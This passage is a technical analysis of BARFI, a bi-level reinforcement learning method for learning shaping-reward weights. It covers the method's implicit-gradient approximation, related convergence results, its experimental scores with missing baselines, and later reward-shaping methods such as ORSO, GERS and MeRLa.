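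At a maximum of the inner objective, the eigenvalues of $H$ are negative, so the series must run on $-H$. This also accounts for the minus sign in the implicit gradient, since $-vH^{-1}A = v(-H)^{-1}A$. In the example at $w = 1$, a series of order 5 with $\eta = 1$ gives −0.242, while the exact value is −0.265. The paper's pseudo-code runs the series on $H$ and leaves out the minus sign, so the implementer has to correct it. In the example, the uncorrected pseudo-code gives −1.23, and the result grows without limit as terms are added.

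The slip hardly matters when the scale is very small, because the first term dominates every later correction. The paper uses an order of 5 and a scale of 0.0005 or 0.001. At 0.0005, the literal and corrected versions differ by less than 0.1% in the example, but both are about a thousand times too small. Six terms at that scale recover the full inverse for an eigenvalue of 2,000, 47% of it for one of 200 and only 6% for one of 20. Long episodes with large rewards can produce eigenvalues in the thousands, which is a reason to keep $\eta$ small. However, a small $\eta$ makes the estimate mostly miss the directions in which $H$ is small, which are the directions in which the policy responds most to a change in reward.

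RMSprop and Adam, the optimisers that apply the outer updates, rescale each step, so a gradient that is uniformly too small does little harm to the reward weights. The learned discount is more vulnerable because its gradient combines the effect on return with the penalty, and the short series shrinks only the effect on return. This biases the updates towards a lower discount.

### The training loop

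BARFI begins with a warm-up. It collects between 30 and 150 episodes with the initial policy, depending on the task, and trains the policy on them with the naive combination as its reward. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Run the current policy for three fresh episodes and use their primary rewards to estimate $v$.
2. Estimate $H$ and $A$ from stored episodes, and update $\phi$ and $\varphi$.
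3. Add the fresh episodes to the store.
4. Make 15 inner updates to the policy with the new reward, each on one stored episode.

The inner loop starts from the policy that the previous cycle produced. After a small change in the reward, the policy it converges to should be close to the old one, so it needs less training. The inner loop also reuses stored episodes, so it needs no new experience of its own.

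In the grid, CartPole and MountainCar environments, $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are linear functions of the state's features, according to the appendix. In the main text, $\phi_1$ can also depend on the action, but in this implementation it does not, so it cannot correct the reward for individual actions. The learned discount starts at 0.99.

Training on stored episodes also changes what the inner loop converges to, because its updates don't correct for the fact that older policies chose the actions. Suppose the store holds the two actions in equal numbers, with blended rewards of 1 and 0.5. Without a penalty, repeated updates converge to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, although the best policy always takes the first action. BARFI can compensate by changing the reward, as Property 3 suggests. If it lowers the second reward to 0, the same updates approach the best policy.

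The estimate of $H$ treats the stored episodes as fixed:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\partial \psi_\theta(S_t,A_t)}{\partial\theta} \sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma_\varphi^{\,j-t}\, r_\phi(S_j,A_j)\Big] - \lambda I,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the store. The formula leaves out the effect of a changed policy on the episodes it will later generate. If the store in the two-action example came entirely from the policy trained at $w = 1$, $H$ would be −0.608 instead of −0.334 and the gradient −0.146 instead of −0.265. The sign is right, but the estimate covers only the response to the existing data. The rest of the response appears over later cycles, as new episodes enter the store.

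### When training stops early

The whole derivation assumes $\Delta = 0$, which 15 updates on single episodes will not usually achieve. The error can be large. If the two-action policy is still untrained at $w = 1$, with $\theta = 0$, the formula gives −0.5, nearly twice the correct value. Away from a maximum, $H$ may also have positive eigenvalues, and then the series on $-H$ does not converge. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite earlier work on implicit gradients that bounds the error when training ends close enough to the resting point, but they do not measure how close BARFI comes.

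They also built a variant that needs no convergence, BARFI unrolled, which differentiates through every inner update. If one update is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\Delta(\theta_k, \phi)$, the effect of the reward on the policy accumulates as

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\phi} = \frac{d\theta_k}{d\phi} + \alpha\Big(H_k\,\frac{d\theta_k}{d\phi} + A_k\Big).$$

The unrolled variant gives the derivative of the training that actually took place, however short it was. But it requires storing every intermediate step, so memory and computing time grow with the number of inner updates, whereas the implicit version needs only the final policy. Gupta and colleagues therefore do not recommend the unrolled variant.

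If unrolling starts from a converged policy, $H_k$ and $A_k$ stay constant, and six updates of size $\eta$ give exactly the Neumann sum of order 5. With more updates and terms, both methods approach $-H^{-1}A$. With six terms and a scale of 0.0005, BARFI therefore captures about as much of the effect of training as six very small training steps would. The paper criticises earlier methods that unroll only one or a few steps for failing to capture the full result of training, and a short series has some of the same weakness.

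### What researchers have proved about convergence

Gupta and colleagues do not prove that the outer loop converges, but a concurrent paper, *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), proves convergence for a closely related method. *PARL* studies learning from human feedback. Its outer loop fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and its inner loop trains a policy on that model. The policy generates the behaviours that people compare, so changing the reward also changes the data used to judge it. Earlier methods ignored this dependence. PARL accounts for it with the same implicit gradient as BARFI, including the inverse Hessian. In simulated robot tasks, with a program standing in for the human judges, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods.

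PARL proves that the average squared size of the outer gradient falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ outer updates. The reward therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and Hessians, a unique best policy for each reward, and Hessian eigenvalues that stay away from zero. It also lets the number of inner updates grow as the outer loop proceeds. The theorem does not cover BARFI, which estimates everything from samples and keeps to 15 inner updates. PARL's printed formula for the Hessian also omits the policy's effect on its own data, the gap described above, even though PARL's inner loop trains on fresh episodes.

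Another of PARL's assumptions is more contentious. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that, for some fixed $\mu > 0$,

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(f(\theta) - f^*\big),$$

where $f$ is the quantity to minimise and $f^*$ its lowest value. The gradient can then be small only near the optimum, so training cannot stall at a bad policy. Chakraborty and colleagues write that common kinds of policy satisfy the condition. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, reply that, without regularisation, they do not. The two-action example supports the second view. With $w = 0$, no penalty and $P(a_1) = 0.001$, the gradient is about 0.001 although the policy falls 0.999 short of the best return. Closer to zero the mismatch gets worse, so no fixed $\mu$ works.

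### Doing without second derivatives

Zeng and colleagues also avoid the Hessian, by training two policies side by side. One maximises the current reward, and the other maximises the same reward plus a small multiple $\kappa$ of the outer objective. The difference between the rewards they collect shows which parts of the reward to raise. In the two-action example at $w = 1$, with $\kappa = 0.1$ and the same penalty on $\theta$, $P(a_1)$ is 0.301 for the first policy and 0.315 for the second. The second policy collects 0.028 less auxiliary reward, and dividing this difference by $\kappa$ gives a gradient of about −0.28, close to the exact −0.265.

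Zeng and colleagues' algorithm updates both policies and the reward together instead of waiting for an inner loop to finish. It adds an entropy bonus to make the PL condition plausible, then gradually removes the bonus so that it ends up solving the original problem. Its guaranteed convergence on that problem is slow. The bound on the squared gradient after $k$ steps shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/10}$, so halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many steps. With a constant entropy bonus, the bound shrinks as $k^{-1/3}$ and halving it takes eight times as many steps, but Zeng and colleagues found that keeping the bonus constant generally gave worse solutions to the original problem. BARFI also keeps its penalty on the policy constant, although the learned reward can partly offset it, as the example shows.

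The proof still assumes an invertible Hessian, because otherwise the gradient that the algorithm approximates may not exist. Strictly, this assumption fails for the policies in the analysis, which store a score for every action in every state. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is zero in that direction, but BARFI's squared penalty on $\theta$ adds curvature there.

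In July 2026, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, removed the Hessian in another way. With an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy has a known form: the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. One can differentiate this formula directly, without asking how training reached it. For a single choice between actions, as in the example, the result is simple:

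$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{Cov}(r_p, r_{aux}).$$

The weight on the auxiliary reward should rise if actions with high auxiliary reward also tend to have high primary reward, and fall if they do not. In longer tasks, the algorithm learns how each action's value depends on the reward's parameters, much as an ordinary agent learns the values themselves.

This method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples to bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many. Zeng and colleagues' figure with a constant bonus is $\epsilon^{-3}$. Saxena and colleagues do not require a unique best policy, but they assume the PL condition for the inner problem and an invertible Hessian at the solution the algorithm follows. If the policy network cannot represent the exponential form exactly, some error remains no matter how much data is used.

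Later work has largely moved away from the inverse Hessian. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) compares six two-level methods, of which only PARL needs second derivatives.

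## What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on four simulated tasks, with auxiliary rewards that ranged from expert advice to its exact opposite. In the two tasks with published scores, BARFI did well with every auxiliary reward, while naively combining the rewards and potential-based shaping each failed with at least one. The tests do not show how much BARFI's gradient method contributed to this success, or whether dropping a bad auxiliary reward would have worked as well.

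| Task | Primary reward | Auxiliary rewards tested |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 for reaching the goal | minus the squared distance to the goal, or 50 for entering the centre |
| CartPole | 1 for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500 | 5 for matching a good controller's action and −1 otherwise, or the same with the signs reversed |
| MountainCar | 1 for reaching the hilltop | 1 for pushing in the direction of motion, or the car's speed |
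| HalfCheetah | forward movement | a penalty on joint torque, at its default size or four times that |

### Scores on CartPole and MountainCar

| Task and hint | Naive combination | Potential-based shaping | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good hint | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 8.98 ± 0.2 | 487.2 ± 9.4 |
| CartPole, bad hint | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 | 475.5 ± 15.5 |
| MountainCar, good hint | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.0 |
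| MountainCar, speed hint | 0.63 ± 0.1 | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 0.90 ± 0.1 |

Gupta and colleagues evaluate the primary return without discounting, so a MountainCar score is the share of attempts in which the car reached the top. They do not define the margins or say how many runs each score averages. They ran the two baselines with both REINFORCE and an actor-critic method, which also learns how much reward to expect from each state, but they do not label the scores by method.

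With a good hint, BARFI did no better than the naive combination. It tied on MountainCar and scored about 2% lower on CartPole. It did better when the hint was bad. On CartPole with the hint reversed, BARFI reached 95% of the maximum score, while the naive agent kept the pole up for only nine steps, about as long as it stays up if the cart is always pushed the same way. This is because the naive agent learned from the sum of the two rewards, in which each correct action is worth −4 (1 for keeping the pole up, minus 5 from the hint) and each wrong action is worth 2. An agent that follows the controller for all 500 steps therefore collects −2,000, while one that knocks the pole over in nine steps collects 18.

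The speed hint is less misleading. A car that rocks back and forth forever at an average speed of 0.03 collects a discounted total of about 3, more than the single reward of 1 for reaching the top. But the car also has to build up speed to climb the hill, so the naive agent still succeeded in 63% of attempts. BARFI did better, succeeding in 90%, although the error margins are wide for a gap of this size.

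Potential-based shaping scored almost the reverse of the naive combination on CartPole because shaping with an action-dependent hint penalises the actions that the hint favours, as explained in the first section. The perfect score of 500 came from this reversal, so it isn't evidence that potential-based shaping resists bad advice.

The same reversal can account for the zero with MountainCar's good hint, since the shaping penalised each push in the direction of motion. The speed hint needs another explanation because it depends only on the state. Property 1 applies here: on average, the shaped update equals the update from the primary reward alone, which is zero until the car first reaches the top. Potential-based shaping could only add noise. (Property 1 assumes a constant potential at the end of every episode. If time runs out, the potential is the car's final speed, which is at most 0.07,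 so a faint signal may remain.)

### What BARFI learned in the grid

When the centre carried a bonus of 50, the naive agent looped. BARFI learned a negative weight there, which kept its agent from doing the same. At good settings, BARFI's agent had an average return in the high nineties out of 100, so it reached the goal in nearly every episode.

Another grid experiment, with 40 random seeds, used an auxiliary reward that was misleading in only one region. Near the goal, the reward was minus the distance to the goal, which encourages the agent to approach. Near the start, it was plus the distance, which encourages the agent to stay away. BARFI learned a negative weight near the start, which turned the misleading reward into a useful penalty that grows with distance from the goal. A single weight for the whole grid could not have corrected the reward near the start without also reversing it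 near the goal.

These maps show only part of the learned reward. The centre experiment's map shows $\phi_3$, and the map for the partly wrong hint shows the net reward as $r_p + \phi_3 r_{aux}$, which leaves out the free term $\phi_1$ and the primary weight $\phi_2$, so it is unclear how much those two terms contributed.

All of these bad hints are also easy for BARFI to repair. Weights that depend only on the state are enough to cancel a bonus at the centre, reverse the CartPole hint everywhere, or change the sign of a distance by region. Such weights cannot separate right from wrong in a hint that is right about some actions in a state and wrong about others, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a hint of this kind.

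The learned discount fell during training on the grid, CartPole and MountainCar. Gupta and colleagues present this as the intended behaviour, but a penalty on the discount would lower it even if the reward never became more informative. The grid's sensitivity tests provide better evidence, since larger penalties on the discount tended to give better returns.

### HalfCheetah

The policy for the running robot HalfCheetah was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. At the default torque penalty, the baselines learned to run, as did BARFI and its unrolled variant. When the penalty was four times as large, only the two versions of BARFI made progress. These results are averages over 15 trials. Plain REINFORCE performed acceptably only after Gupta and colleagues subtracted a running average from its returns.

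They offer HalfCheetah as evidence that BARFI scales to high-dimensional problems. The task does test the method with a neural network and continuous actions, but the learned reward was much simpler than in the other tasks:

$$r_\phi = \phi_1 + r_p + \phi_3\,r_{aux}.$$

In HalfCheetah, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_3$ are constants that do not depend on the state. Episodes always last the same number of steps, so $\phi_1$ adds the same total to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best. BARFI therefore effectively had to learn only $\phi_3$, the weight on the torque penalty. In CartPole, the three parts of the reward are linear functions of the state's Fourier features (cosine waves of different frequencies). At the order used in the experiment, a full set has 256 features, which gives 768 adjustable weights across the three parts.

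Gupta and colleagues also kept the discount fixed in HalfCheetah, to test only whether BARFI could recover from a badly chosen weight. The task therefore tests BARFI with a larger policy but not with a larger learned reward.

Even the policy network was small, with 774 parameters for the robot's 17 sensor readings and six joint torques. Its matrix of second derivatives has about 600,000 entries, and a computer can invert it directly in well under a second. The test was therefore too small to need BARFI's approximations.

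### Sensitivity and cost

Gupta and colleagues took the best configuration for the grid with the centre bonus and varied one setting at a time, with 50 runs for each value. The step sizes for the policy and for the reward weights mattered most. In the published plots, returns range from about 20 to 100 in the most sensitive case, but stay between about 91 and 99 for six of the nine settings. A designer with a new task would therefore need to tune the step sizes carefully but could probably leave most other settings alone.

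The experiments took 15 to 16 CPU-years in total (a CPU-year is one processor thread running for a year). The grid and CartPole took about three each, MountainCar about four, and HalfCheetah five to six. The total covers the whole project, so it doesn't show how much computing time a single BARFI run takes.

### Comparisons the tests leave out

The most important missing baseline is training on the primary reward alone. It is not among the listed methods or in the legends of the published learning curves. Without it, we can't tell whether BARFI made use of a bad hint or only did as well as an agent that never received one. This omission matters most on CartPole, where the primary reward arrives at every step and REINFORCE can learn without a hint. If REINFORCE scored 500 on the primary reward alone, BARFI's 475.5 would mean that the bad hint still did slight harm.

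On MountainCar, potential-based shaping with the speed hint scored zero. Its average update matches that of the primary reward alone, so this score suggests that an agent without a hint would also have failed. If so, BARFI's score of 0.90 is evidence that it extracted something useful from an imperfect hint.

A second missing baseline is the naive combination with an adjustable weight, $r_p + w\,r_{aux}$, which the experiments tested only with $w = 1$. Gupta and colleagues tuned about a dozen settings for BARFI, whereas plain REINFORCE has two or three. The same tuning effort could instead go into trying five or ten values of $w$ and keeping the one with the best primary return. This would be a direct alternative to BARFI in HalfCheetah, where BARFI learned only one useful number. It would work less well for the partly wrong hint, which needs different weights in different places.

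The experiments also do not compare BARFI with BiPaRS, the earlier method for weighting a hint by its effect on the true reward, or with any other published method that learns a reward. Gupta and colleagues describe BARFI as complementing such methods, and criticise most of them for unrolling too few training steps. They test that kind of unrolled gradient, but only as a variant of BARFI. The experiments use neither PPO nor SAC, two widely used training algorithms that usually learn much faster than REINFORCE. Gupta and colleagues note that similar updates could be derived for other algorithms, but the experiments do not show whether BARFI would still help a stronger one.

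Some of BARFI's advantage could also come from reusing data. It stores past episodes and uses them to make 15 policy updates for every three new episodes. The baselines don't store episodes and use one per update, so they presumably make only three updates over the same three episodes. An agent that makes five times as many updates may learn faster per episode even with the same reward. Testing a baseline that also reused old episodes would separate the effect of data reuse from that of BARFI's learned reward.

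Gupta and colleagues did not test BARFI without the Neumann correction, which approximates the inverse Hessian. They tried orders 1, 3 and 5 but not 0. At order 0 the gradient reduces to a constant times $vA$, which measures how a change in the reward would alter the next small policy update. This is close to the one-step gradient in Zheng and colleagues' 2018 method. With the tiny scale that BARFI uses, the later terms mostly make the gradient longer without changing its direction much, and the optimiser largely cancels changes in length. BARFI might therefore perform about as well at order 0, where it needs no second derivatives of the policy. If so, the two-level objective would explain more of its success than the implicit gradient does.

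The paper names a source file but does not link to the code. No later study appears to have run BARFI as a baseline.

### Later tests of the same idea

Other researchers have since tested ways of choosing a shaping reward by how well the agent does on the real task. In *ORSO* (2024), Zhang, Hong and colleagues chose from a fixed set of 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions that the language model GPT-4 wrote for each task. ORSO keeps a separate policy for each candidate. In each round it picks one candidate, trains that policy a little further and measures its return on the task reward. Its best selection rule stops training a weak candidate's policy once that candidate's accumulated shortfall matches the best candidate's.

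Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO with PPO on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to manipulating objects with a robot hand, with 27 runs per task. At the largest training budget, ORSO earned 56% more task reward on average than a method that trains every candidate reward function for the same length of time. It matched or beat reward functions designed by human experts. By their estimate, ORSO reached expert-level performance about as fast on one graphics processor as that method did on up to eight.

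ORSO's experiments include an agent trained on the task reward alone, a baseline missing from BARFI's experiments. ORSO also needs no derivatives, so it works with any training algorithm. However, it can only choose among candidate reward functions. If each is good in one region and bad in another, ORSO cannot combine their good parts as BARFI did in the grid, although it can use the language model to generate a new set.

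*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) uses a two-level search to help robots cope with unfamiliar physics. Its method, GERS, trains a policy in one standard simulation and scores it in 25 others with altered gravity, mass or friction. The shaping reward is a weighted sum of the robot's state and action values. An evolutionary algorithm generates 60 sets of weights at a time, trains a policy with PPO on each, and shifts the next sets towards the weights that scored best. The search uses only the final scores from the altered simulations. Usaratniwart and colleagues do not test BARFI, but they cite it among the gradient methods that cannot be used in this setting because they need full records of what the agent did.

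They then tested the policies in 100 new simulations. Domain randomisation, the main alternative, trains directly on the altered simulations. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five trials.

| Task | PPO in one simulation | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
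| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with only five trials per method, none could have been. The lowest p-value a rank-sum test can give with five trials on each side is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. On InvertedPendulum and Hopper, every GERS trial beat every plain PPO trial, which gives that lowest p-value.

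The shaping may not have caused the gains. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies in each generation, and this selection could raise scores even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a control with a fixed reward. A full run of the search takes about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for the PPO baseline.

In July 2026, Chu's *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applied a looser form of the idea to language models. Its method, MeRLa, adds a learned shaping term to a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. Chu trained the eight-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-3-8B using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Over three runs, MeRLa raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%, and the win rate on AlpacaEval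 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%.

MeRLa learns its shaping term beforehand from pairs of responses, by giving the preferred response a higher reward, and then freezes it. It does not choose the shaping by how well the trained model performs, so it does not test BARFI's central idea. Chu does not cite or run BARFI.

Chu also argues that because the shaping is built from a potential, it doesn't change the best policy. Without discounting, the shaping terms for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ add up to $u(x,y) - u(x)$, where $u$ is the potential. Ng and colleagues' guarantee that the best policy stays the same holds only if $u$ is the same for every finished response. In that case, the shaping would add the same amount to every response to a prompt, which would have no effect on GRPO because it only compares those responses with one another. The gains therefore suggest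 that MeRLa changed what the model was trained to do, much as a better reward model would.
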